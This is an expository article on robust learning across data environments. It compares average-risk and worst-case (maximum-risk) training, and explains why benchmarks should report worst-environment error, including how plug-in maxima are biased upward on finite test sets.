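# Evaluating robust learners by their worst-environment error, and why the test should match the training objective

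## Environments, risks and two training objectives

Distributionally robust learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that studies predictors that must work under more than one data distribution. Ordinary theory assumes that a model is used on the same distribution it was trained on. But real data often come from several different sources, and a model with a small error on the combined data can still have a large error on one source. Robust methods aim to keep the largest error on any single source small.

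An *environment*, also called a *domain* or *group*, is a source of data with its own distribution of inputs and outcomes. Hospitals are a common example. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, used nine intensive-care databases, covering 400,000 patients on three continents, to predict outcomes such as a patient's blood lactate level four hours ahead. The databases differ in their equipment and software, in how readily staff prescribe certain drugs or order a blood test, and in their patients. One comes from a children's hospital in China, and another holds only patients with a suspected infection. What counts as one environment is partly the analyst's decision. The largest database pools 207 American hospitals, which an analyst could instead treat as separate environments. Environments also need not be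 places. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, grouped bird pictures by kind of bird and background, so waterbirds pasted onto a land background formed one group.

Take a predictor $f$ that turns inputs $X$, say a patient's measurements, into a guess at an outcome $Y$. A *loss* $\ell$ scores a single guess; for a numerical outcome it is usually the squared error $(Y-f(X))^2$. The *risk* of $f$ in environment $e$ is the loss to expect on a fresh patient from that environment:

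$$R_e(f)=\mathbb{E}_e\big[\ell(Y,f(X))\big].$$

Nobody observes a risk directly. A test set only gives an estimate of it.

Each environment has its own risk, and there are two common ways to summarize these risks in one number. The *pooled risk* is the average loss over all observations. If environment $e$ supplies $n_e$ of the $n$ observations, this risk equals $\frac{1}{n}\sum_e n_e R_e(f)$, which is the plain average of the risks when the environments are equally large. The *maximum risk* is $\max_e R_e(f)$, the largest risk across a stated set of environments. The set has to be stated because adding an environment can raise the maximum but never lower it.

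Each of these numbers gives a training objective. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the standard way to train almost anything, looks for the predictor that solves

$$\min_f \sum_e n_e R_e(f),$$

with averages over the training data in place of the true risks. *Maximum risk minimisation*, which Freni, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, abbreviate to MaxRM, solves

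$$\min_f \max_e R_e(f)$$

instead, again with training averages standing in for the risks. Sample sizes enter the first formula and not the second. In the intensive-care data the largest database holds 188,257 patient stays and the smallest 2,583, so an ERM fit to all nine, counting by stays, would give the largest about 73 times the weight of the smallest. Under MaxRM the small database counts for as much as the big one, although its risk is harder to estimate.

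The two objectives can lead to different predictors. Suppose three hospitals supply equally many patients, and the choice lies between two predictors with these invented risks:

| Predictor | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Pooled risk | Maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

ERM yields A and MaxRM yields B, and neither choice is a mistake. Predictor A is very accurate in two hospitals but much less so in the third, while B is less accurate in the first two but reduces the third's risk from 9 to 6. The ERM choice also depends on how many patients each hospital contributes. If Hospital 3 supplied 80% of the patients and the others 10% each, A's pooled risk would be 7.5 and B's 5.7, so ERM would also yield B. The maximum risks would not change.

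The two objectives conflict only when there is a trade-off between environments. If one predictor is best in every environment, it minimises both objectives. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the conflict also disappears when a model is flexible enough to bring every training loss to zero. People comparing methods for minimising the maximum loss therefore sometimes build in a trade-off deliberately. *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights* (2026) uses synthetic groups constructed so that the predictor with the smallest average loss does not have the smallest worst-group loss.

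### Three risks for regression

For numerical outcomes, "the risk" can mean at least three things. Freni and colleagues train and test with all of them:

$$R_e^{\mathrm{MSE}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f(X))^2]$$

$$R_e^{\mathrm{NRW}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f(X))^2]-\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]$$

$$R_e^{\mathrm{Reg}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-f(X))^2]-\inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\mathbb{E}_e[(Y-g(X))^2]$$

The first risk is the *mean squared error*. The second, the *negative reward*, is the mean squared error minus the error of always predicting zero in the same environment. The third, the *regret* (some papers say excess risk or excess loss), is the mean squared error minus the lowest error that any predictor in the class $\mathcal F$ achieves in that environment. Smaller is better for all three. The negative reward is normally below zero, and a positive value means the predictor does worse than always predicting zero.

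The case for mean squared error is that it measures the error people actually have to live with, and it needs no baseline. Its weakness in a maximum is noise. Write the outcome in environment $e$ as $Y=f^e(X)+\varepsilon$, where $f^e$ is the true average outcome for given inputs and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Then

$$R_e^{\mathrm{MSE}}(f)=\sigma_e^2+\mathbb{E}_e\big[(f^e(X)-f(X))^2\big].$$

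No predictor can change the first term. If one hospital's outcomes are much noisier than the rest, it can have the highest risk under every predictor, and training then fits only that hospital.

The negative reward comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, who wanted a linear model that explains some variance in every part of a mixed dataset. They found the zero baseline appealing because they wanted to avoid doing worse than a constant prediction, and zero is the natural constant since they assume outcomes centred at zero. Subtracting $\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]$ from the risk also removes the noise variance. Since $\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]=\mathbb{E}_e[f^e(X)^2]+\sigma_e^2$, its $\sigma_e^2$ cancels the one in the risk, which leaves $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)f^e(X)]$.

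Regret is an old idea in decision theory that Agarwal and Zhang (2022) brought into this field in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*. It helps separate environments that are hard to predict from environments where the model could do better. If $\mathcal F$ contains the true $f^e$, the regret is exactly the second term of the formula above, the squared distance between the predictor and $f^e$. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, give a clinical reason for using regret. Their groups are patients who had different sets of tests, and a group with fewer tests may have a higher error simply because its records contain less information. Zero regret, however, means in every group that no predictor in the model class would have a lower risk. Computing regret requires the lowest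 reachable risk, which is unknown and must be estimated. Konti and colleagues estimate it by cross-validation within each group, then lower the estimate, because one that is too high would hide part of the group's regret.

Another invented example, with the same predictors A and B, illustrates the effect of the subtractions. In the three hospitals, always predicting zero gives errors of 9, 10 and 12, and the lowest reachable errors are 1, 1 and 6.

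| Risk | Predictor | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | A | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Mean squared error | B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Negative reward | A | −8 | −8 | −3 | −6.33 | −3 |
| Negative reward | B | −5 | −5 | −6 | −5.33 | −5 |
| Regret | A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 3 |
| Regret | B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2.33 | 4 |

A's average risk is exactly 1 lower than B's, whichever risk one uses. B has the lower maximum under mean squared error and negative reward, but A has the lower maximum under regret, because most of the error in Hospital 3 is unavoidable.

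In general, both alternatives have the form $R_e(f)-c_e$, where $c_e$ depends on the environment and not on the predictor. Summed over environments, the constants shift the ERM objective by the fixed amount $\sum_e n_e c_e$, so the same predictor minimises it. Inside a maximum, they can change which environment is worst and therefore which predictor is optimal. Meinshausen and Bühlmann make this point for explained variance and Konti and colleagues for regret. MaxRM therefore requires a choice among the three risks, which ERM does not, and that choice is not settled. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, favour the reward, partly because regret becomes computationally intractable once one adds general prior knowledge about the target. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*,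 identify regression problems where minimising the worst-case risk provably gives poor regret. Agarwal and Zhang themselves construct a case in which the minimax-regret solution is arguably worse than the minimax-risk solution.

### Three families of robust learner

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) is the usual form of MaxRM for neural networks. Hu and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for shifts in the mix of labels, and Oren and colleagues in 2019 for shifts between data sources. Sagawa and colleagues then developed a training algorithm that scales to large networks and provably converges for convex losses. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example from one group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows with the example's loss, and rescales all the weights to sum to one. It then updates the network's parameters to reduce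 the loss on that example, with a step size proportional to the group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses therefore gain influence over the network. Formally, group DRO minimises the risk on the worst mixture of the groups, which equals the maximum risk over the groups because the worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group.

Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2014) proposed *magging*, or maximin aggregating, to reduce the computation needed for the robust fit from their work on explained variance. The analyst fits one predictor per environment, by any method, and then combines them in a weighted average. The weights are non-negative, sum to one, and make the mean square of the combined predictions as small as possible. The reasoning behind this minimization is that effects that differ in sign across environments tend to cancel, while no such weighting can average away an effect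 that is present in every environment.

Suppose, for example, that a single input has mean zero and variance one in two hospitals, and that the outcome rises by 1 per unit of input in the first and by 3 in the second. A predictor with slope $\beta$ has negative reward $\beta^2-2\beta$ in the first hospital and $\beta^2-6\beta$ in the second. For positive $\beta$ the first is larger, and it is smallest at $\beta=1$. This is also the magging estimate, the weighted average of 1 and 3 closest to zero. If the slopes were −1 and 3, magging would return a slope of zero and ignore the input. Minimising the maximum mean squared error with equal noise gives the midpoint instead, which is 2 for slopes 1 and 3, and 1 for slopes −1 and 3. So magging in its original form minimises the maximum negative reward, not the maximum mean squared error. It also relies on the inputs having the same distribution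 in every environment. Freni and colleagues prove that when the input distributions differ, the predictor with the smallest maximum risk is generally not a weighted average of the per-environment predictors.

Their own method, the *MaxRM random forest*, is the newest of the three families. A random forest averages many regression trees. Each tree cuts the input space into regions, called leaves, and predicts one constant value per leaf, usually the mean outcome of the training observations in it. The main version of the method grows the trees in the usual way, keeps their cuts, and recomputes each tree's leaf values. To do this, it finds the smallest number $z$ for which some set of leaf values keeps the tree's risk at or below $z$ in every training environment. Unlike in an ordinary tree, the leaf values must be chosen together, because changing one may alter which environment is worst.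 The problem is still convex, so standard solvers can handle it, and switching from mean squared error to negative reward or regret only adds a constant to each environment's limit. The forest then averages the adjusted trees with equal weights. Slower versions also take the maximum risk across environments into account when choosing the cuts.

### Objective, selection rule and criterion

All these methods have a *training objective*, the quantity that training minimises. Researchers usually train many versions of a model, with different settings or stopping times, and keep one. The *selection rule* is the score they use to pick it, normally computed on separate validation data. The *criterion* is the quantity they report on the test data. These three are easy to confuse, but each can be an average or a worst case, and each can use a different loss.

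In their forest experiments, Freni and colleagues deliberately match the test to the training objective, so they evaluate forests trained on maximum regret by maximum regret. Work on classifiers matches the two less closely. In their main benchmark, Sagawa and colleagues train some networks by ERM but stop training every network at the point with the best worst-group validation accuracy. Their ERM results therefore combine an average-loss objective with a worst-case selection rule. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) chooses the robustness setting by worst-group validation accuracy and the stopping time by the lowest mean loss, then reports both mean and worst-group accuracy. *GRIT* (2025) compares two selection rules on the same validation examples. One uses the lowest accuracy among eight groups, and the other uses an average of the group accuracies weighted towards the groups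 common in training.

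## How an average across environments hides a bad one

A low average risk puts only a loose limit on the largest one. If the loss is never negative, no single risk can exceed the sum of all $K$ of them, so the plain average $\bar R(f)$ and the maximum risk satisfy

$$\bar R(f)\;\le\;\max_e R_e(f)\;\le\;K\,\bar R(f).$$

With three environments, the largest risk can be three times the average, and with fifty it can be fifty times. Unequal sample sizes can widen the gap further, because an environment that supplies 1% of the observations could have a risk 100 times the pooled risk. A predictor would reach these extremes only if it were perfect in every other environment. A simulation by Freni and colleagues, simple enough to solve by hand, gives a better idea of how far apart the largest and average risks can be in practice.

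### Three environments, solved by hand

The simulation has one input $X$, uniform on $[-4,4]$ in every environment. The outcome follows a line with a bend at zero, plus noise $\varepsilon$ with variance $1/4$:

$$Y=\begin{cases}a_e X+\varepsilon & \text{if } X<0\\ b_e X+\varepsilon & \text{if } X>0.\end{cases}$$

The slope pairs $(a_e,b_e)$ are $(-1/2,\,4)$ in environment 1, $(3,\,1/2)$ in environment 2 and $(5/2,\,1)$ in environment 3. Environments 2 and 3 are similar, but environment 1 slopes the other way on the left and is much steeper on the right.

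Take a predictor that is also a bent line, with slopes $a$ and $b$. As before, its risk is the noise variance plus the mean squared gap between its line and the true one. Negative inputs add $(a_e-a)^2$ times their contribution to the mean of $X^2$, which is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X^2\mathbf 1\{X<0\}\big]=\frac18\int_{-4}^{0}x^2\,dx=\frac83,$$

and positive inputs contribute the same amount. The risk in environment $e$ is therefore

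$$R_e(a,b)=\tfrac83\big[(a-a_e)^2+(b-b_e)^2\big]+\tfrac14 .$$

If each slope pair is a point in the plane, a predictor's risk in an environment is the noise variance plus $8/3$ times the squared distance between their points. The average risk is smallest at the centroid of the three environments' points, $(5/3,\,11/6)$. The maximum risk is smallest at the centre of the smallest circle that contains all three. Here the points lie on a line, since each pair of slopes adds up to $3.5$, so that centre is $(5/4,\,9/4)$, the midpoint between the two outermost points, environments 1 and 2.

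No predictor of any other shape can do better. The inputs have the same distribution in every environment, so predicting the mean of the three true lines at each $x$ gives the lowest average risk, and that mean is the bent line just found. The maximum risk is at least the average of the risks in environments 1 and 2. By the same reasoning, that average is smallest at the midpoint of their two lines, where both risks equal 16.58 and environment 3's is lower. So 16.58 is the lowest maximum that any predictor can reach.

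The formula gives the following risks. The third predictor, which is not in the paper, is as far from the centroid as the second but on the opposite side.

| Predictor | Slopes | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | (5/3, 11/6) | 25.29 | 9.73 | 3.95 | 12.99 | 25.29 |
| Lowest maximum | (5/4, 9/4) | 16.58 | 16.58 | 8.58 | 13.92 | 16.58 |
| Mirror image | (25/12, 17/12) | 35.84 | 4.73 | 1.18 | 13.92 | 35.84 |

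The second predictor's average risk is 0.93 higher than the first's, but its maximum is 8.70 lower. The second and third have the same average, although the third's maximum is more than twice as high. Their averages match because the average is $12.99+\tfrac83 d^2$, where $d$ is the predictor's distance from the centroid, so the direction has no effect. The average is also almost flat near its minimum, so many quite different predictors have nearly the lowest average. The centroid lies closer to environments 2 and 3 than to environment 1 because those two are close together and outnumber it.

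Freni and colleagues also trained forests on this problem, with 1,000 observations split evenly among the environments, and tested them on fresh data from the same three environments. They tried an ordinary forest and several versions of the MaxRM forest. The post-hoc version recomputes the leaf values of finished trees. The global version recomputes all leaf values after every cut, and the local version recomputes only those of the two new leaves. Another version keeps the trees as they are and changes only their weights in the forest's average.

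| Predictor | Pooled mean squared error | Maximum mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 12.82 | 24.88 |
| MaxRM, tree weights only | 13.50 | 20.90 |
| MaxRM, post-hoc | 13.65 | 16.75 |
| MaxRM, global | 13.75 | 16.54 |
| MaxRM, local | 14.71 | 18.06 |
| Lowest possible average | 12.99 | 25.29 |
| Lowest possible maximum | 13.92 | 16.58 |

The fitted forests come close to the two theoretical solutions. The ordinary forest's pooled error of 12.82 is below the theoretical minimum of 12.99, but the test sets are finite and the difference is within the paper's margin of error. The post-hoc forest's pooled error is 0.83 higher than the ordinary forest's, but its error in the other column is 8.13 lower, and someone who might have to use the model in environment 1 needs that column. A reader who saw only the pooled column might reasonably conclude that the robust method reduces accuracy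 and has no benefit.

Of the ten forests in the full comparison, the two with the lowest pooled error also have the highest maximum error across environments. The two measures mostly agree on the other eight. For instance, the local versions are the worst of the eight on both. So pooled error is still useful for comparing methods that make a similar trade-off between environments. It fails when only one method gives up some average accuracy to protect the worst environment, which is usually the comparison of interest in a paper on robust learning.

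### What benchmarks put in the last column

Much of the research on learning from several environments is called *domain generalisation*, which aims to predict well in an environment that supplied no training data. The field's reporting habits owe a lot to DomainBed, a testbed that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) because earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and tuning rules. They ran fourteen algorithms on seven image datasets. For each dataset, they withheld one environment at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the withheld one. They averaged these accuracies within each dataset, then averaged the seven results to get one number per algorithm.

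ERM reached 66.6% on this final average. The best algorithm, CORAL, which aligns the statistics of a network's internal features across environments, reached 67.5%. The paper's conclusion that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point is therefore about averages. An appendix lists the accuracy in every environment, but the ranking and the advice to practitioners to use ERM or CORAL are based on the averages.

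Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, shows how an average can hide failure in one environment. Its handwritten digits are divided into two classes and coloured so that colour matches the label 90% of the time in the first environment, 80% in the second and only 10% in the third. A network trained on the first two can learn to rely on colour, which makes it almost always wrong in the third. With settings chosen on validation data from the training environments, ERM scored 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%. The average, 51.5%, is close to chance, but none of the three scores is. Adaptive risk minimisation had the highest average, 56.2%, more than four points above the rest, but its lead came entirely from the two easier environments. In the third it scored 10.2%, and all fourteen algorithms scored between 9.8% and 10.5%.

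Recent papers have largely kept the convention. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks to compare methods that combine, say, video with sound, and their tables end in a column headed "Mean". In one task the networks diagnose faults in a motor from its vibration and sound, and the environments are four operating conditions. MOOSA has the highest mean accuracy, 78.23%, and also the highest accuracy in the first condition, though that is only 51.08%. ERM gets 69.90% and 42.25%. Lower in the table the two rankings differ, and SimMMDG beats NEL by 3.3 points on the mean but trails it by 4.6 points in the first condition. That condition can be learned, since a network trained directly on it reaches 99.83%. The table has no error bars, so it doesn't show how stable the lower rankings are.

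### Does the reversal survive its error bars?

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, reprint DomainBed's results for PACS, a dataset of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and add newer methods. The last column is "Avg", and the caption explains that bold marks the best average. These are the results for ERM and CORAL, with the standard errors restored from the appendix of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz:

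| Test environment | ERM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 84.7 ± 0.4 | 88.3 ± 0.2 |
| Cartoon | 80.8 ± 0.6 | 80.0 ± 0.5 |
| Photo | 97.2 ± 0.3 | 97.5 ± 0.3 |
| Sketch | 79.3 ± 1.0 | 78.8 ± 1.3 |
| Average | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 86.2 ± 0.3 |

CORAL has the higher average, but ERM is ahead by 0.5 points on sketches, the hardest environment for both. The standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{1.0^2+1.3^2}\approx1.6$ points, so a fresh set of runs could easily reverse the order, and the gap is too small to show that the average picks the wrong method. CORAL's lead comes mainly from art paintings, where it gains 3.6 points, far more than the noise. It changes little elsewhere, so the table gives no evidence that CORAL would help someone who needs a classifier for sketches. The reprinted table leaves out the standard errors of the older methods, so its readers cannot compare these gaps with the noise.

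A more convincing reversal appears in Yeom and colleagues' table for OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles. Their method, RC-Align, averages 70.9%, while SWAD, an earlier method that averages a network's weights over part of the training run, averages 70.6%. In the hardest environment, clip art, RC-Align gets 54.4% (± 0.4) and SWAD gets 57.7%. RC-Align makes up those 3.3 points with an equal gain on art, and small gains on the other two styles put it ahead on average. The table gives no standard error for SWAD, but it would have to be about 1.6 points for the gap to shrink to two standard errors. In DomainBed's runs on the same environment, twelve of the fourteen algorithms had a standard error of one point or less. So this reversal is probably real, though the two results come from different papers and may reflect differences in tuning.

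Two methods can also have nearly the same average accuracy but differ a lot in their worst environment. TerraIncognita is a DomainBed dataset of wildlife photographs from four camera locations. Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different environments, averages 47.9% there, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features that support the same classifier everywhere, averages 47.6%. At the hardest location, Mixup gets 33.9% (± 1.4) and IRM 39.6% (± 0.8), a gap of about three and a half standard errors. However, each standard error comes from only three repetitions, and a search through fourteen algorithms can turn up a large gap by chance. The result also depends on how the settings were chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected them by withholding one training environment at a time, Mixup got 37.9% at that location and IRM got 24.9%, with a standard error of 10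 points. The similar averages do hide a difference between the runs, but this evidence is too weak to call IRM the safer algorithm.

### Reporting the low end, or the spread

Some benchmarks already report something other than an average. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications, and worked with experts in each field to choose a metric for each. As a rule, they use the average error when the test environments are new, and the maximum error when the test environments also appear in training but in different proportions. The individual datasets do not follow that rule strictly:

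| Dataset | Task | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Species in photos from new camera traps | F1 score, averaged over species |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Genetic treatment of cells in new laboratory batches | Average accuracy |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Properties of molecules with new structures | Average precision, averaged over 128 assays |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads in images from new countries | Accuracy, averaged over imaging sessions |
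| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention demographic groups | Lowest true positive or true negative rate over eight groups |
| FMoW | Land use in later satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Household wealth in new countries | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | Star ratings by new reviewers | 10th percentile of accuracy over reviewers |
| Py150 | Next piece of code in new repositories | Accuracy on class and method names |

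Four of the ten WILDS datasets are evaluated by performance on the worst group or at the low end of the distribution: CivilComments, FMoW, PovertyMap and Amazon. PovertyMap tests on countries absent from training and Amazon on reviewers absent from training, so testing on new environments does not require averaging across them.

In a satellite-image example from Koh and colleagues, a model identifies land use correctly in 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of images from Africa, and the benchmark uses the lower figure as the model's score. The dataset has far fewer African images, so an average over all images would be closer to the American figure.

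A worst-case metric still averages within each group it compares. PovertyMap's metric is the lower of the urban and rural correlations, so it can hide a model's failure in a single country. Amazon's is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers, so a tenth of them have an accuracy at or below the reported one, possibly far below. This is a sensible compromise with thousands of reviewers, because the lowest accuracy among them would depend heavily on who happened to have few reviews.

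Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DGSAM*, propose reporting the standard deviation of accuracy across test environments next to the mean. They argue that the average alone "can be misleading", because a high value may come from test environments that closely resemble the training ones and mask failure on the less similar ones. On PACS, ERM has a mean of 85.5% and a standard deviation of 7.0 points. The newer method SAGM raises the mean to 86.6%, but also raises the standard deviation slightly, to 7.2. Song and colleagues point out that SAGM improves little or even does worse on cartoons and sketches, where ERM was weakest. Their own method, DGSAM, has a mean of 88.5% and a standard deviation of 5.2, with a small loss on photos, the easiest environment, and clear gains on the other three.

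Their objection to reporting only the average is sound, but the standard deviation is an awkward remedy because it also falls when a method gets worse in its best environments. On DomainNet, a dataset with six visual styles, their table gives the lowest standard deviation, 15.0, to a method called VREx, compared with 19.1 for ERM. In the DomainBed results, VREx is less accurate than ERM in all six environments, and its spread is small mainly because its accuracy fell furthest below ERM's where ERM did well. Readers who also check the mean would avoid mistaking VREx for the better method, since its mean is nearly nine points lower than ERM's.

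Even together, the two numbers leave the worst accuracy open. For $K$ accuracies with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ (dividing by $K$), the lowest one satisfies

$$m-s\sqrt{K-1}\;\le\;\text{lowest accuracy}\;\le\;m-\frac{s}{\sqrt{K-1}} .$$

DGSAM's mean accuracy of 88.5% and standard deviation of 5.2 over four environments could come from three accuracies of 91.5% and one weak result of 79.5%, or from three of 85.5% and one unusually good result of 97.5%. A column with the lowest accuracy would distinguish these cases and take no more space than the standard deviation.

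Yeom and colleagues report worst-environment accuracy in part of their paper, for versions of the datasets where some classes are rare and class frequencies differ between environments. RC-Align has the best average on all five of these datasets and the best worst-environment accuracy on four. On the fifth, the wildlife data, it leads on average (83.9% to 83.0%), but an earlier method called BoDA leads in the worst environment (74.6% to 73.5%). The margins of error are 0.7 and 0.4 points, so the 1.1-point gap in the worst environment could be noise. The worst-environment results mostly agree with the averages here, which the averages alone could not have shown.

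### The case for averages

One good reason averages remain popular is that they are less noisy than results from a single environment. If the accuracies in $K$ environments have independent errors with the same standard error $s$, their average has standard error $s/\sqrt K$, which is half of $s$ when there are four environments. The difference is even larger on PACS because accuracy on sketches is especially variable. ERM's standard error is 0.2 points for the average and 1.0 for sketches. Given the standard errors in the table above, ERM and CORAL would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the average to reach two standard errors, and by 3.3 points on sketches. Few new methods improve on old ones by that much, so a benchmark that used only the hardest environment often couldn't rank methods reliably.

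Second, the average can be exactly what the user wants to know. Suppose a share $w_e$ of a model's future cases will come from environment $e$. Its expected loss is then the weighted average $\sum_e w_e R_e(f)$, which equals the pooled risk when the shares match those in the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state a related assumption for one of their rules for choosing settings, which averages accuracy over withheld training environments. The rule treats environments as draws from a common distribution and aims for the best expected performance over future draws. A company that serves many regions may want the best expected performance too, if it can offset a loss in one region with a gain in another. The worst-case predictor would be a poor choice for such a company. In the simulation above, that predictor improves environment 1 but raises the risk from 9.73 to 16.58 in one of the other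 two environments and from 3.95 to 8.58 in the other.

This argument requires the future mix of environments to resemble the tested one, and we can calculate how closely from the simulation. Suppose environment 1 supplies a share $p$ of future cases and the other two split the rest equally. The predictor with the lowest tested average has expected loss $25.29p+6.84(1-p)$, and the worst-case predictor has $16.58p+12.58(1-p)$. These are equal at $p\approx0.40$. Environment 1 supplied one third of the test data, so a rise of seven percentage points is enough to make the worst-case predictor better even on average. If gains elsewhere cannot compensate the people in environment 1, as is usually the case for patients at a hospital, the average is the wrong criterion for them at any $p$. Computing the average already requires the error in each environment, so reporting the largest one as well requires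 no further experiments.

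## Estimating the largest error from a finite test set

The obvious estimate of the largest error is too high on average. Here the trained model is held fixed, so variation from retraining is ignored. Each environment $e$ has $n_e$ test observations that were not used in training, and the model's average loss on them, $\hat R_e$, estimates its risk $R_e$. The obvious estimate of the largest error is the largest of these averages, $\max_e \hat R_e$, called the *plug-in maximum*. The maximum errors that Freni and colleagues report for their forests are plug-in maxima.

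### Why the largest estimate is too high

Each $\hat R_e$ on its own is unbiased, so its average over many possible test samples is $R_e$. The maximum is a convex function, and Jensen's inequality says that the mean of a convex function is at least the function of the means:

$$\mathbb E\big[\max_e \hat R_e\big]\;\ge\;\max_e \mathbb E\big[\hat R_e\big]=\max_e R_e .$$

We can also see this without the inequality. Let $e^*$ be the environment with the largest true risk. In any test sample, the largest estimate is at least $\hat R_{e^*}$, which equals the largest true risk on average. Sometimes another environment has a higher estimate by chance, so the maximum is too high on average. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the bias is zero only if $e^*$ is certain to have the largest estimate.

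Suppose five environments each have 400 test cases and a true error rate of 0.20. Each estimate then has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/400}=0.02$. The largest of five independent standard normal variables has mean 1.163, so the expected plug-in maximum is $0.20+1.163\times0.02\approx0.223$. The bias shrinks quickly as one environment's true error rate rises above the others. In the table, the other four stay at 0.20 and every standard error is 0.02.

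| True error in the worst environment | Expected plug-in maximum | Bias | How often this environment has the largest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (five-way tie) | 0.223 | 0.023 | 20% |
| 0.22 | 0.230 | 0.010 | 49% |
| 0.24 | 0.243 | 0.003 | 79% |
| 0.26 | 0.261 | 0.0006 | 95% |

The last column shows why the "worst environment" often changes with a new test sample. When the true gap is one standard error, the wrong environment has the largest measured error about half the time.

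No estimator removes the bias in every case. Van Hasselt cites proofs of this for normal and many other distributions, and gives the intuition that a reasonable estimator varies smoothly with the data, whereas the true maximum has a kink wherever two risks cross. If we split the test set, using one half to pick the worst environment and the other to estimate its error, the estimate is biased downwards because the first half sometimes picks the wrong environment. In the second row of the table, a half-sized sample picks the right environment only about 40% of the time, so the split estimate is too low by about 0.012 on average. The plug-in maximum was too high by 0.010, so splitting doesn't make the bias any smaller here, and it adds variance.

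*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections for the mirror-image problem of estimating the value of the best treatment in an experiment, and none was best in every case. For estimating the value of the truly best treatment, the uncorrected maximum had the least bias when the treatments differed a lot, a bootstrap correction when they differed moderately, and cross-fitting, a form of sample splitting, when they were equal. The paper also distinguishes the largest true value from the true value of the candidate with the highest estimate. For errors, the second can never exceed the first, so the uncorrected maximum overstates the second by at least as much as the first. Reading "0.24, at Hospital 3" as an estimate of Hospital 3's own error is therefore more biased than reading it as an estimate of the largest error across hospitals.

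### The bias can weigh more on the robust learner

Maximum risk minimisation tends to produce ties, which is exactly where the bias is largest. Suppose the risks are convex and continuous in the predictor, and that at the solution $f$ only environment 1 has the largest risk. If some other allowed predictor $g$ had a lower risk there, one could move a small step from $f$ towards $g$. Convexity gives

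$$R_1\big((1-t)f+tg\big)\le(1-t)R_1(f)+tR_1(g)<R_1(f),$$

and for a small enough $t$ the other risks would still be below the new maximum. So $f$ was not the solution after all. Either at least two environments share the largest risk, or the solution is already the best possible predictor for the worst environment. In the three-environment simulation solved by hand above, environments 1 and 2 tie for the largest risk under the predictor with the lowest maximum, whereas the predictor with the lowest average has a clear worst environment.

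Now compare two invented models on the five test sets of 400 cases. The robust model has a true error of 0.22 everywhere. Its rival has 0.24 in one environment and 0.20 in the other four. The robust model's true maximum is lower by 0.02, but the expected plug-in maxima are

$$0.22+0.023=0.243\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.24+0.003=0.243 .$$

The robust model's whole advantage disappears. Since the rival also has the lower average, 0.208 against 0.22, robust training would look like wasted effort in a typical results table. Testing both models on the same cases doesn't fix this, because each model's bias depends on how close together its own risks are.

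This result is derived, not measured. A five-way tie is also an extreme case, since the argument guarantees only a tie between two environments. If two environments tied and the rest had much lower risk, the bias would be $0.564\times0.02\approx0.011$. The tie is exact only for the risks that training minimises, so the fitted model's true risks will usually be close but not equal. Near ties still produce a similar bias, which always shrinks as the test sets grow.

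### How many environments, and how small

Dividing a fixed number of test cases among more environments raises the bias because each estimate gets noisier and the maximum is taken over more estimates. The next table shows this for 2,000 cases divided equally among environments that all have a true error of 0.20.

| Environments | Cases in each | Standard error | Expected plug-in maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
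| 2 | 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.020 | 0.223 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.028 | 0.244 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.275 |

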